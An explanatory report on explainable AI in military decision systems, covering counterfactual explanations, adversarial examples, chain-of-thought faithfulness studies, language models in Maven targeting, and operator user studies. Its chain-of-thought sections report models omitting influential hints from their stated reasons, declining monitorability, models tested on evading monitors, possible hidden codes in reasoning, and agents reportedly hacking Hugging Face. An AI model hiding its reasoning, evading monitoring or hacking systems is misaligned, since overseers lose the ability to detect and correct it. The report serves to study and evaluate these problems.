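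The counterfactuals for black students always changed their race to white, which showed that the network's predictions for those students depended on race. Wachter and colleagues warn that counterfactuals that leave race unchanged do not show that a network ignores it. The counterfactuals for white students left race unchanged, although the same network was using it. Similarly, if a tester suspected that an aircraft classifier treated an airline's home country as a sign of hostility, a counterfactual that changed the country would confirm the suspicion, but a hundred that changed only speed and altitude would not rule it out.

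### Counterfactuals and adversarial examples

When the input is a photograph, the nearest input with a different label is usually the same photograph with pixel changes too faint for a person to see. Security researchers already produced such images deliberately and called them adversarial examples. In one well-known case, a recogniser labelled a 3D-printed turtle as a rifle. Wachter and colleagues call the smallest change that alters an image's label "a counterfactual by a different name", but at the time they did not consider counterfactuals reliable explanations of images.

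Researchers disagree about how far counterfactual explanations differ from adversarial examples. Browne and Swift (2020), in *Semantics and explanation*, regard them as formally equivalent, since both are the closest input to which the model gives a chosen different label. They argue that the difference is in what the inputs mean to people, who can make sense of "speed" but not of one pixel's brightness. Pawelczyk, Agarwal and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring Counterfactual Explanations Through the Lens of Adversarial Examples*, identify conditions under which popular methods for producing the two are equivalent, and derive limits on how much their results can differ. The review *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020) keeps the terms separate because researchers on adversarial examples have different aims and rarely care whether a change is realistic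 or whether anyone could make it.

Freiesleben (2020), in *The Intriguing Relation Between Counterfactual Explanations and Adversarial Examples*, objects that aims cannot define either concept because they vary from user to user. He proposes that an adversarial example must be an input the model gets wrong, whereas a counterfactual can be one it gets right or wrong. A classifier that never made a mistake would therefore have no adversarial examples, but it would still have counterfactuals, since every picture of a 3 would have a nearest picture of a 9.

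This distinction is useful for the aircraft classifier. If the crew of an airliner repairs its transponder, N changes from 1 to 0 and the label correctly changes to "not hostile". If the crew of a bomber transmits a false civilian signal, the input changes in the same way, but the new label is wrong. The counterfactual explanation is identical in both cases, and a hostile crew could use it to evade the system. Freiesleben notes that explanations can disclose enough about a model to help an attacker, so an armed force would have reason to restrict who can request them.

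Freiesleben also explains why the search so often produces adversarial images. The possible combinations of pixels vastly outnumber the training photographs, and a model's labels are unreliable for images unlike those it was trained on. Some of these unfamiliar images are very close to any given photograph, whereas photographs of a different object are usually far away. The nearest image with a different label is therefore likely to be mislabelled.

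His second, lesser distinction is that an adversarial example only has to be close enough to the original input to deceive, while a counterfactual should be as close as possible. Otherwise it may include changes that had no effect on the output. An explanation that the aircraft would have passed with a transponder signal and a speed of 440 knots would be true, but an operator would wrongly infer that the lower speed was necessary.

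Engineers do not always make these distinctions. Di Francesco and colleagues, writing about weld inspection, describe counterfactual analysis as a way of generating adversarial examples. A weapons tester needs to know which kind of counterfactual a supplier means. If noise too faint to see changes the output from "tank" to "truck", the tester has found a serious weakness in the recogniser but has learned almost nothing about what in the scene produced the output "tank".

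### Counterfactual images

Most researchers restrict the search to realistic images so that people can see and interpret the changes. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (Bender, Herrmann and colleagues, 2025) defines the task as minimising d(x, x′), the distance between the original image x and the altered image x′, provided that the label changes and x′ belongs to M, the set of images that could plausibly occur. Nobody can list that set, so a second network has to approximate it.

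The second network is often a diffusion model, which learns to remove noise from images and can turn pure noise into a convincing picture in many small steps. To explain a label, the program adds some noise to the original photograph and has the diffusion model clean it up. It then computes the slope of the classifier's score back through the cleaning steps and uses it to adjust the image slightly towards the other label, repeating the process until the label changes. The cleaning steps suppress much of the faint speckle that would make an adversarial example. Some programs also restore the original pixels wherever the change is unimportant. *From Visual Explanations to Counterfactual Explanations with Latent Diffusion* (Luu, Le and colleagues, 2025) first chooses the region to modify with a method that highlights important parts of the image. If that method highlighted the wrong region,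 the counterfactual would change the wrong region too.

The resulting picture depends on both the recogniser and the diffusion model. Suppose a recogniser labels a vehicle in a drone photograph as a truck, and an analyst requests the nearest image that it would label a missile launcher. The program returns a launcher surrounded by trees. The recogniser may associate trees with launchers. Or the diffusion model may have added the trees because its training images showed launchers mainly in forests, even though the trees had no effect on the recogniser's label. To find out, an engineer can copy only the trees into the original photograph and run the recogniser again, then do the same with only the new vehicle.

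Two papers describe the underlying problem in general terms. *Looking in the mirror* (2025) points out that an external encoder, the network that compresses an image before another network redraws it, can bias a counterfactual if the encoder is not aligned with the classifier. *Faithful Model Explanations through Energy-Constrained Conformal Counterfactuals* (2023) defines a plausible counterfactual as one that fits the data, and a faithful one as one that fits what the model has learned about the data. If the recogniser has learned to recognise patches of forest as launchers, a faithful counterfactual of a launcher should look like forest, and a plausible one that shows a realistic launcher would hide the fault.

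Bender and colleagues tested whether existing methods expose such faults. One set of artificial images shows a small square on a plain background, and the brightness of the two is correlated. The square's brightness is supposed to determine the label, but the classifier learned to use the background, which covers more pixels. A good counterfactual should therefore change the background. The researchers compared their own method, SCE, with three earlier methods based on diffusion models. All figures are percentages.

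| Method | Attempts that changed the label | Changed labels confirmed by a second network | Background changes, relative to the expected rate | Errors removed by retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 3.4 | 100.0 | 36.7 | 0.0 |
| DiME | 31.9 | 28.4 | 0.0 | 9.3 |
| FastDiME | 24.0 | 36.7 | 7.4 | −3.3 |
| SCE | 100.0 | 96.1 | 103.9 | 93.4 |

The second network was trained to imitate the classifier from different starting weights, so a change that altered the output of only one network was probably an adversarial quirk. For the last column, a simulated user with perfect knowledge of the task used the counterfactuals to correct the training data.

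The earlier methods mostly failed to change the label, and when they succeeded, they seldom did so by changing the background. SCE does better mainly because it searches on a smoothed copy of the classifier, whose score changes more gradually, and then checks the result on the original. Without the smoothing, it changed the label in only 2 per cent of attempts. An analyst who received no counterfactual from one of the older methods could easily have assumed that the classifier was robust.

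SCE's advantage was much smaller on real images. In a set of tissue samples, all the malignant samples came from one hospital and all the benign ones from another, much as all of an army's tank photographs might come from one training ground. Retraining with SCE's counterfactuals removed 22.0 per cent of the classifier's errors, compared with 16.3 per cent for FastDiME. The artificial images have only four properties that vary, so they are easier to search thoroughly than photographs.

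Kelly, Yaacov and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Medical Image Counterfactuals using Causal Explanations*, object to the second network altogether, on the grounds that it means explaining "one black-box model using another". Their own method changes an image that the classifier considers healthy into one that it considers diseased, without a generator:

1. For each image that the classifier labels diseased, the program hides different combinations of regions to find a minimal set of pixels that is enough for that label. It stores these sets for later use.
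2. It takes the healthy image and finds the most similar diseased one in the store.
3. It places a small rectangle on the healthy image and moves the pixel values inside it, step by step, towards values from the stored set.
4. If the label does not change, it tries a larger rectangle. Once the label has changed, it smooths the edges.

Kelly and colleagues compared this with a diffusion model and with a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which one network produces images and another is trained to tell them from real ones. They used 560 brain scans and 277 photographs of skin lesions that existing classifiers had labelled healthy. On the brain scans, the better version of their method changed the label in 85 per cent of cases while staying within a strict limit on how different the image could look. The GAN changed the label for most scans, but pixel by pixel, each of its pictures differed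 more from its original than 99 per cent of pairs of different scans differ from each other. Its pictures also closely resembled one another. Kelly and colleagues infer that the GAN turned every scan into a single type of image that the classifier labels diseased. Such a picture would explain very little about the particular scan.

Their alternative can only use values from diseased images already in the store, so it may miss an unusual sign of disease. It also finds the important pixels by covering the rest with a fixed value, usually zero, so it has the same difficulty as heatmaps with the choice of baseline. The edits do not have to look like disease, and Kelly and colleagues consider this an advantage because an auditor wants to know if a meaningless patch can change a diagnosis. They have not yet tested whether clinicians find the pictures useful. A tester of target recognisers could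 try the same approach with stored images of launchers, but the results from brain scans do not show how well it would work on radar or aerial images.

### How hard the nearest counterfactual is to find

For the aircraft classifier, a few lines of algebra give the smallest change in each input that would change the output. The calculation is much harder for most models. With 30 yes-or-no inputs there are about a billion combinations, and with 60 about a billion billion, which is too many for a program to try.

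*On the Hardness of Computing Counterfactual and Semifactual Explanations in XAI* (Artelt, Olsen and Tierney, 2026) reviews mathematical results on how hard these explanations are to compute. A problem is tractable if the time needed to solve it grows no faster than some fixed power of its size. It is NP-hard if any method that made it tractable would also make a large family of notoriously difficult problems tractable. Most experts believe that no such method exists.

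| Model and task | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Single decision tree | Tractable |
| Weighted sum with a threshold, like the aircraft classifier | Tractable |
| The same weighted sum, if a neural network must also judge the result plausible | NP-hard |
| Sum of many decision trees | NP-hard |
| Neural network with a common type of layer (ReLU) | NP-hard |
| The same network, if the counterfactual must remain valid after changes to the model | NP-hard |

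Artelt and colleagues prove that finding an approximately optimal counterfactual can be as hard as finding the best one. Their theorems concern the objective of Wachter and colleagues, with binary inputs. If NP-hard problems have no efficient algorithms, as experts believe, then no efficient algorithm can guarantee a result within any fixed multiple of the best one, or even within a multiple that grows exponentially with the size of the model. This applies to neural networks with a single hidden layer, sums of decision trees, and nearest-neighbour classifiers.

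These results describe the worst case, and a typical case may be much easier. They do not cover continuous inputs, such as speed or, for practical purposes, pixel brightness. No one has established how hard it is to find counterfactuals that respect causal relations, a gap that Artelt and colleagues call alarming. They recommend accepting reasonably good counterfactuals and studying how well the usual search methods do on average.

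Exact methods exist. *Model-Agnostic Counterfactual Explanations* (2019) turns the search into a series of logical problems for the kind of solver engineers use to verify software. However, the proofs imply that an exact method will take impractically long on some models. When a supplier describes a counterfactual for a neural network as the smallest possible change, a reviewer should ask whether a solver proved it or the search just found nothing smaller.

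The last row of the table matters to armed forces that update their models often. Suppose retraining changes the altitude coefficient in the aircraft classifier from 0.1 to 0.09. At 26,000 feet the score becomes 0.5 + 2 − 2.34 = 0.16, so the new version labels an aircraft "hostile" that the old version would have passed. An operator who had learned that the classifier passes such aircraft above 25,000 feet would be relying on an explanation of a model no longer in use.

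Artelt and colleagues also cover semi-factual explanations, which describe a change that would not have altered the output. The aircraft would still have been labelled "hostile" if only its speed had changed, to 350 knots (a score of 0.3), or only its altitude, to 20,000 feet (a score of 0.5). With both changes together, the score is −0.5 and the label changes. A display that listed the two semi-factuals separately might reassure an operator, since they suggest that a small error in one reading would not change the label, but it could also make the label seem more secure than it is.

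### Agents that act over time

The same kind of search can find a change in sensor readings that would have made an agent steering a vehicle or aircraft act differently. For example, a drone that turned back with 38 per cent of its fuel left might have continued with 45 per cent. Researchers do something similar with language models when they change a detail in a prompt and compare the answers.

This explains one action, but a commander may want to know what would have happened if the drone had continued. In a simulation, the developers can find out by replaying the mission from the moment of the choice. They save the complete state at that moment, including positions, speeds, fuel, the agent's memory and the state of the random-number generator. They then change one thing (the drone's situation, what its sensors report, or the action itself) and let the simulation run.

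If the developers keep the random numbers the same, any difference between the two runs comes from the change they made. A lucky shot could still decide one pair of runs, so they should repeat the comparison with many sets of random numbers. To take an invented example, finding that the drone reached its target in 62 of 100 runs after turning back and refuelling, and in 35 of 100 after continuing, is much more informative than a single replay. Forcing the drone to continue may also put it in a situation it would never have entered by itself and has hardly encountered in training. If it then flies badly, the replay shows how this agent copes with the unfamiliar situation, and continuing might have been the right choice for a better pilot.

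Investigators of a real flight have no saved state to reload, so they have to infer the conditions from what the instruments recorded. The computer scientist Judea Pearl set out a procedure for doing this with a structural causal model, a set of equations that each describe how one quantity depends on others and on unmeasured background conditions.

Suppose a jet-powered drone had to fly 60 kilometres to reach a convoy. It chose an airspeed of 10 kilometres a minute and arrived after 7.5 minutes, but the convoy had left after 5.5. The investigators want to know if it would have arrived in time at 12 kilometres a minute. Their model has one equation, in which T is the flight time, D the distance, S the airspeed and H the unmeasured headwind:

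T = D / (S − H)

Pearl's three steps are:

1. Abduction uses what happened to infer the background conditions. The drone covered 60 kilometres in 7.5 minutes, or 8 a minute, so the headwind was 2 kilometres a minute.
2. Action changes the quantity in question and leaves the inferred conditions alone. The investigators set S to 12.
3. Prediction solves the equations again. The drone would have covered 10 kilometres a minute and taken 6 minutes, so it would still have been too late.

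If the investigators had skipped the first step and run a new simulation in still air, the faster drone would have taken 5 minutes. They would have blamed the agent's choice of speed for a failure that the wind made unavoidable at either speed.

The answer is reliable only if the equation is correct. An engine that delivered 80 per cent of the chosen speed would have produced the same flight record as the headwind, but a drone with that engine set to 12 kilometres a minute would have flown at 9.6 and taken 6.25 minutes. If the convoy had left after 6.1 minutes, the faster drone would have caught it under the headwind model but missed it under the engine model. The investigators could not tell from the flight time alone which model is right, so they would need separate evidence, such as weather reports or engine data.

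The counterfactuals of Wachter and colleagues concern only the model's output for a different input, so they involve no such inference. They can be exactly right about the agent and still not help determine what would have happened to the convoy.

Strategy games are convenient for studying such explanations because researchers can save and replay every state. *Explainable AI*, by the American defence contractor Charles River Analytics, describes CAMEL, a project in DARPA's Explainable AI programme that used a real-time strategy game. The company claims that its explanations give a causal rather than correlational understanding of how the system makes decisions, and that user studies found increased trust and better collaboration between people and AI. These are claims about its own product, and explanations that are plausible but not faithful could also increase trust. Researchers could test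 the causal claim directly by using an explanation to predict how the agent would act in a changed game state, then replaying the game from that state.

Charles River Analytics also lists two projects, RELAX and EXTRA, that aim to make agents trained by reinforcement learning understandable. One of its scientists has developed agents that the company describes as explainable by construction, and is using the approach to learn the behaviour of drone swarms in cities. If people could read such an agent's rules directly, they could see without a separate search which changes would alter its actions. They would still need a simulation to find out what those actions lead to.

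In combat, that simulation has to include an opponent. If the drone continues in the replay, whether it survives depends on how the simulated enemy reacts, and the programmers may have based those reactions on past exercises. The further the replay runs beyond the changed moment, the more the outcome depends on their assumptions about the enemy rather than on the drone's policy.

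## Whether a language model's stated reasons are its real ones

Heatmaps and most counterfactuals come from a separate program, but a decision-support system built on a language model can write out its own reasons. Some systems add a rationale, a justification that follows the answer. Others produce a chain of thought, in which the model works through the question in writing before it answers. Developers train reasoning models to do this at length.

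A language model writes a chain of thought or a rationale as it writes everything else, one token at a time. It has learned in training what a sensible justification looks like, but no step checks which parts of a brief led to the recommendation. Its stated reasons can therefore be plausible without being faithful to how it reached the recommendation. A chain of thought is more likely to be faithful than a rationale because the model draws on it when producing the answer, but it may still omit other things that influenced the answer.

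### Changing one detail of the prompt

Engineers can test stated reasons by changing one detail of a brief and running the model again. If the recommendation changes, they check whether the new reasons mention that detail.

In an invented example, a model recommends the northern of two drone routes in each of 100 briefs. The engineers add a sentence to every brief saying that the brigade commander prefers the southern route. The model then recommends the southern route in 40 of them, and 10 of those 40 rationales mention the commander's preference. The disclosure rate is 10 out of 40, or 25 per cent. The rate excludes the 60 unchanged recommendations because the preference made no visible difference to them.

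The other 30 rationales may be accurate and still not give the real reason for the change in recommendation. For example, one might correctly cite thinner cloud over the southern route. But the original brief contained the same weather report, and the model recommended the northern route, so the cloud cannot explain the change.

Language models usually select their words partly at random, so some recommendations would change even if the engineers ran the same brief twice. If 8 of the 100 switched to the southern route without any added sentence, about 8 of the 40 changes probably had nothing to do with the commander. The disclosure rate would then be nearer 10 out of 32, or 31 per cent. A test report should include the results of rerunning the unchanged briefs as a control.

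### Disclosure rates from 2023 to 2026

In 2023, Turpin and colleagues introduced a way to test whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones, in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added misleading cues, such as an answer attributed to an expert, to difficult reasoning questions. The cues systematically influenced the models' answers, but the chains of thought did not mention them.

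In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, applied the test to two reasoning models in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They inserted six types of hint into multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. Young reports that when a hint changed a model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint only 25 per cent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39 per cent. Chains of thought that left out the hint tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length and apparent thoroughness are not reasons to trust a chain of thought. Further training that rewarded correct answers raised the rates of acknowledgement modestly before they levelled off.

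Young repeated the experiment on 12 models whose weights anyone can download, using 498 questions and hints that always pointed to a wrong answer. The text hints changed 10,276 answers. Young then used two methods to check whether the models acknowledged the hints. In the first, another language model (Claude Sonnet 4) judged whether the chain of thought depended on the hint. In the second, a program counted any telltale phrase, such as "the professor said", as an acknowledgement, and passed cases without one to a panel of three models.

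| Hint | Answers changed | Acknowledged, according to the single judge (%) | Acknowledged, according to phrases and panel (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "You chose this answer before" | 650 | 35.5 | 68.6 |
| An expert's opinion | 2,034 | 53.9 | 97.3 |
| An answer key in the question's data | 1,531 | 69.9 | 60.4 |
| The answer an automatic grader expects | 2,829 | 77.7 | 80.6 |
| An answer key obtained without permission | 3,232 | 79.4 | 88.4 |

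Of the hints, the expert's opinion is the most like a superior's view in a military brief, and its measured rate of acknowledgement depends heavily on how acknowledgement is defined. The professor was mentioned in 97 per cent of the chains of thought, but the judge found that only 54 per cent treated the professor's opinion as a reason for the answer. A rationale could similarly mention that the commander prefers the southern route, then give the cloud as the whole reason for choosing it. No people labelled the texts to check which figure was more accurate, and a supplier could report either one for the same set of texts.

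The overall rate was 69.7 per cent according to the single judge, and individual models ranged from 39.7 to 89.9 per cent. Size did not explain the differences, since two models with 32 billion weights scored 56.3 and 81.0 per cent. DeepSeek-R1 scored 74.8 per cent, almost twice the rate Chen and colleagues had found. Young suggests that the hints were more explicit, the judge's criterion was broader and the model may have been updated. The higher figure is therefore poor evidence that reasoning models' stated reasons became more complete in the intervening year.

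Young also compared the chain of thought with the final answer shown to the user. A simple keyword search found a mention of the hint in about 87.5 per cent of the chains of thought but only 28.6 per cent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, the figures were 93.0 and 0.0 per cent. Young interprets the gap as systematic suppression. A simpler possible explanation is that the models were instructed to select an answer but not to report what had influenced it. Either way, an officer who saw only the final answer would seldom have learned about the hint.

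### Whether the reasons help to predict the model

Planting a hint in a question can't show whether a model's stated reasons are its real ones if the model ignores the hint, and stronger models may ignore more hints. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) therefore tests whether a model's explanation helps an observer predict its answers to similar questions.

They gave 18 models descriptions of real cases, such as a patient who might have heart disease, and collected each model's answer and explanation. They then chose another case from the same records that differed in at most two details. Five other models predicted how the first would answer the new case, once with its explanation and once without. The measure is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

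(accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rose from 80 to 86 per cent, the result would be 0.06/0.20, or 30 per cent. The 18 models scored between 11 and 37 per cent. A model's own explanations also helped more than those from other models that gave the same answer, even when the other models were stronger. This suggests that a model's explanation of its own answer contains some information about the model that an outsider could not supply.

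However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one case, GPT-5.2 had to decide whether a car should continue and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, and explained that it followed a principle of not intervening when the death tolls were equal. When Mayne and colleagues swapped the men and women, it chose to swerve. Under the stated principle, the car should have continued both times, but an officer who read only the first answer would have had no reason to doubt the explanation.

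These were yes-or-no questions, mostly about health, business and ethics, so the percentages cannot be applied to military briefs. A tester could use the same method on military briefs if they had a large collection of past ones that differed in a few details.

An officer can also ask a model what would have changed its recommendation, and an engineer can check the reply by making that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) tested models in this way and found that larger models were much more likely to name a change that altered their answer. Mayne and colleagues, however, found no clear trend with size among the leading commercial models. The two results concern different abilities, since a model may identify one change that would alter its answer without giving a full account of its criteria.

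### When the model needs the text

Chains of thought may still be worth reading despite these results, because a model may be unable to do a long task without writing. A standard transformer has a fixed number of layers, which limits how much it can compute before producing the next token. For a longer calculation, it has to write down intermediate results and use them later. A model planning fuel for a convoy over twelve stages, for instance, may need to keep a running total in its text. If so, a reader can follow the total and find the stage where it went wrong.

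Even if a model needs its chain of thought to reach an answer, the words may not mean what they appear to mean. Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, distinguish several ways a chain of thought can be unfaithful, and no single test detects them all.

| How the text can mislead | Test | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| It justifies an answer the model had already reached | Change a detail of the prompt | The answer changes, but the text omits the detail |
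| Writing it allows extra computation, but the words do not describe that computation | Insert a mistake into the text | The answer does not change |
| Its wording carries a hidden code | Reword it without changing the meaning | The model performs worse |

In the convoy example, a tester could change the running total from 340 litres to 640 and let the model continue. If the final figure did not change, the model was probably not using the written total, although it might instead have noticed the mistake and corrected it. Young reports that Lanham and colleagues ran similar experiments on earlier Claude models and found that how much the text influenced the answer varied greatly from task to task.

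A chain of thought can reveal misconduct even if it leaves out some of what influenced the model. For example, if a model writes that it will skip a required check, a reader can stop it. Researchers use "monitorability" to mean how well a person or another program can detect such behaviour from the chain of thought. Davies and Bearman cite a 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face. OpenAI has said its chain-of-thought monitoring would probably have caught the activity if it had been running.

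Monitorability has since declined in some of the most capable models. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra reports that the model's chain of thought is less monitorable than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The finding comes largely from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to evade monitoring. OpenAI found no evidence of reasoning hidden in ordinary-looking text, and suggests that the risk may be largely limited to tasks that need less reasoning. This supports the argument for reading the chain of thought on long tasks. But according to Davies and Bearman, OpenAI also found that Astra can do many more tasks without any chain of thought, so the argument applies to fewer tasks. Google DeepMind has described Gemini 4 Argon as harder to monitor than its earlier models, though still legible.

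Training can also make the chain of thought less informative. If developers penalise a model for writing down bad intentions, it may learn to leave them out but behave as before. A military customer's request for tidier reasoning could have this effect. Finding aims that a model never writes down is a task for audits.

Buyers may not be able to read a model's original chain of thought. Davies and Bearman note that developers have reasons to withhold it, since competitors could use it to train their own models and it sometimes contains dangerous information. They recommend giving access to qualified outsiders, including governments. They also want developers to publish how much better a monitor performs with access to the chain of thought than with access only to the model's actions. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind all publish such comparisons, but on different tasks and with different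 measures, so buyers cannot use them to rank the models.

### What is known about language models in American targeting

The public record on targeting mostly concerns the Maven Smart System, which grew out of Project Maven. It combines intelligence reports, drone video, satellite images and maps (Terrill, 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*). More than 100,000 people use it, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Defence officials say they used it to identify and bomb over 2,000 targets in the first 96 hours of the 2026 war with Iran, an average of one every three minutes, and that it processes about 6 million pages of text a day. RUSI's *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines* describes the scale and pace of the operations as new, since armed forces had already been building AI into targeting for nearly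 a decade.

Reports of what the language models did are less certain. In *The Pentagon keeps promising to follow the law when using AI*, Lyngaas reports that unnamed sources told CNN Claude had searched the data and flagged potential targets for commanders. The Decoder relays a Washington Post report that Maven, with Claude embedded in it, suggested hundreds of targets, gave their coordinates and ranked them by importance. The BBC's sources said that Claude and other language models helped identify potential targets and prepare one-page reports for superiors, according to the Polish broadcaster TVN24.

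These accounts do not separate the language models' contribution from that of the rest of Maven. Klare (2026), in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, cites senior officials who said that the Pentagon relied on Maven to identify top-priority targets and help choose weapons, a description that could fit several of its components. Forecast International's *AI in Iran* (2026) calls it a mistake to treat Claude as the main driver of target selection. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told a Senate committee that people make the lethal decisions. Investigators have not publicly established whether AI contributed to the strike on a school in Minab.

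The models have also changed. The Pentagon confirmed in October 2026 that it had stopped using Anthropic's products after a dispute with the company over limits on military use. Shyam Sankar, the chief technology officer of Palantir, which develops Maven, said that the change had no operational impact, as Stan (2026) reports in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. According to the French technology site Clubic, he said the replacements included models from xAI, OpenAI and Google, as well as open-weight models. His is a supplier's assessment, and it does not cover whether the new models' stated reasons are as faithful as Claude's. Disclosure rates differed by 50 percentage points between the models in Young's experiment, so testers would have to measure each replacement separately.

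### A rationale for a nominated target

It is not publicly known whether Maven attaches a written rationale to each target. Suppose a similar system nominated a building as a command post because four vehicles with antennas were parked outside, radio traffic had doubled since Monday, and a captured document named the street. An analyst could check each claim against the images, the intercepts and the document. If the vehicles turned out to belong to a television station, the case for the nomination would be weaker. These checks are worth making even if the rationale does not reflect how the model chose the building, because they test the evidence that the building is a command post.

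The rationale would not establish why the model chose that building. The brief might also have contained an old target list with the same address, or a note that the commander expected to find a headquarters in the district. If either decided the nomination, the model could have produced the three supporting facts afterwards. All three could be true while the rationale left out contrary evidence, such as laundry on the balconies and a bakery van every morning. The analyst therefore has to check the three facts and also search the original sources for signs of civilian use. The argument from long tasks offers limited reassurance here, because the model may be able to judge one building without depending on its chain of thought.

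An engineer could remove the old target list from the brief and run the model several more times. If the building usually disappeared from the nominations, the list had mattered and the rationale had left out an important influence. If the building remained, the model did not need the list, but the commander's note could still have been enough. The engineer would therefore also have to run the model without the note, and then without both.

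Investigators of a mistaken strike would also need the model's original chain of thought, if the system had saved it. If they asked the model weeks later why it nominated the building as a target, they would only get a new rationale, which they would have to test in the same way.

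## Whether explanations help the people who must decide

Even a faithful explanation may not help the operator who reads it. The operator may have only seconds to look at it, may not know what a normal explanation looks like, or may take its mere presence as a sign that the system works. Measuring how often this happens requires experiments with people.

### An operator with three buttons

The Future Combat Air System (FCAS) is a European project to supplement and eventually replace aircraft such as the Eurofighter from 2040 onwards. *FCAS Ethical AI Demonstrator* (Osswald, Bartolosch and colleagues, 2023) describes a simulation of one task, built to help people discuss the ethics of AI in such a system. The user operates a drone that flies ahead of the main force and looks for air-defence vehicles among civilian buildings. A recogniser marks possible targets in the video, and the user presses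 a button to confirm each detection, reject it or mark it for further investigation. A LIME heatmap of the detection appears next to the video. The developers needed an explanation method that only requires querying the model, because they had no other access to Airbus's recogniser.

Osswald and colleagues include the heatmap to keep the operator in meaningful control and expect it to help users judge the quality of the recogniser's labels. The demonstrator records users' reactions, but the paper reports no results from them. To find out whether the heatmap helps, researchers would have to measure three outcomes that studies often confuse: whether operators like the system, whether they can predict what it will do, and whether they make better decisions with it.

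In a hypothetical example, operators judge 100 detections, of which 80 are air-defence vehicles and 20 are civilian trucks that the recogniser has mislabelled.

| Operators' decisions | Without heatmaps | With heatmaps |
|---|---|---|
| Air-defence vehicles confirmed, out of 80 | 70 | 78 |
| Civilian trucks confirmed, out of 20 | 4 | 12 |
| Correct decisions, out of 100 | 86 | 86 |

The operators are right equally often in both conditions, but with heatmaps they confirm three times as many civilian trucks. This is overreliance, accepting a system's output when the person could have known it was wrong. The heatmaps also reduce the opposite error, algorithm aversion, or rejecting correct output, from ten cases to two. A study that reported only overall accuracy would not show either change.

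The operators might still say they preferred having the heatmaps. They might also have learned to predict the recogniser's output, for instance by noticing that it labels trucks with ladders as missile launchers. Knowing this would improve their decisions only if they could recognise a ladder truck in the video themselves.

### What DARPA's user studies found

About 12,700 people took part in the user studies of DARPA's Explainable AI programme. About 10,800 of them worked through an experiment unsupervised, for example on Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks, and a researcher guided the other 1,900. Turek's slides summarise the findings in a few lines and do not give the size of any effect.

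People preferred systems that explained their decisions to systems that only gave decisions, but explanations improved their performance only when the task was difficult enough. An operator who can see that a vehicle is a bus gains nothing from a heatmap of it. Explanations helped more when the AI was wrong and were particularly valuable for unusual cases. However, the mental effort of interpreting them could make performance worse. According to the slides, measurements can also change over time, so a short trial may not show how people will use a system after months of practice.

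In one of the programme's studies, Rutgers University and GE Healthcare worked on a system that looks for collapsed lungs, a common battlefield injury, and explains its diagnoses by showing similar examples. Radiologists who used it could predict the algorithm's answer better than they could predict whether the patient had the condition. The examples evidently taught them something about the algorithm, but this result does not show that they diagnosed patients better with it.

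In another project, at the University of California, Berkeley, users could give a self-driving car written advice that changed its behaviour. This raised their trust significantly more than explanations alone did. People may reasonably trust a system more if they can correct it, but trust is a separate outcome from safe driving. The advice also made the driving safer, according to the slides.

The findings are plausible and come from many experiments. Their relevance to a drone operator is less certain, because 85 per cent of the participants were unsupervised and the slides do not include the number who had any military experience.

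### Explaining agents that play games

A programme-funded team at Oregon State University studied whether explanations help people decide when to let an agent act for them. *From “no clear winner” to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process* (Dodge, Anderson and colleagues, 2021) looks back on several of the team's experiments. In the first, an agent controlled a tank in a simple strategy game and repeatedly chose which of four areas to attack. The 124 participants tried to predict each of 14 choices, then saw what the agent did. One group got no explanation, a second saw saliency maps (heatmaps of what the agent focused on), a third saw bars showing how much of each type of reward the agent predicted for each action, and a fourth saw both the maps and the bars.

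At the end of the two-hour session, the participants wrote down how they thought the agent worked, and the researchers scored their descriptions. Only the group with both explanations did significantly better than the group with none. In the prediction task, the reward bars were more helpful than the saliency maps, but success varied greatly from one choice to the next in every group. No group showed signs of improving with practice.

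The team then built an agent for a game based on StarCraft 2. The agent plans by looking ahead through a tree of possible moves and replies. The full tree is a complete and accurate record of how the agent reached its decision, but it is too large for a person to take in, so the display showed only part of it. In a study of 22 students, the 11 who could see the agent looking ahead made 48 comments about its reasoning that drew on the explanation, while the 11 who saw only its immediate options made 20 such comments.

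Participants also had to put effort into working out for themselves how to use the explanations. Dodge and colleagues therefore adapted the after-action review, a procedure that the US Army devised in the mid-1970s for learning from exercises. Before each stage of the game, the participant says what ought to happen. Afterwards, they describe what did happen, use the explanation to say why, and suggest what the agent should change. At the end, they draw general lessons from all the stages.

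The researchers tested the review on people who knew strategy games but had no background in AI. Everyone saw the same explanations, but only some followed the review procedure. Those who did reported 13.2 problems on average, compared with 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the agent's ten known flaws, and a significantly larger share of their reports were correct. The experiment does not show which part of the procedure caused the improvement. Dodge and colleagues think predicting the agent's move first may stop people from passively going along with it.

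This is good evidence that explanations can help people without AI expertise find faults. But those people were reviewing a recorded game and had time to think. An operator with a few seconds per detection could not follow the same procedure.

An explanation that people like can also mislead them. *Loss in Value* (Hamid, Dodge and colleagues, 2025) describes a study of 69 people who tried to predict an agent's moves in an enlarged version of noughts and crosses. About half of them used a redesigned display that listed the five moves the agent had rated highest on its previous turn, and more than a third of this group commented that the list was useful. One of those five moves was usually a good prediction if the game continued along the same lines. But when the latest move changed the course of the game, the list was out of date, and people who had seen it still chose from it significantly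 more often than people who had not.

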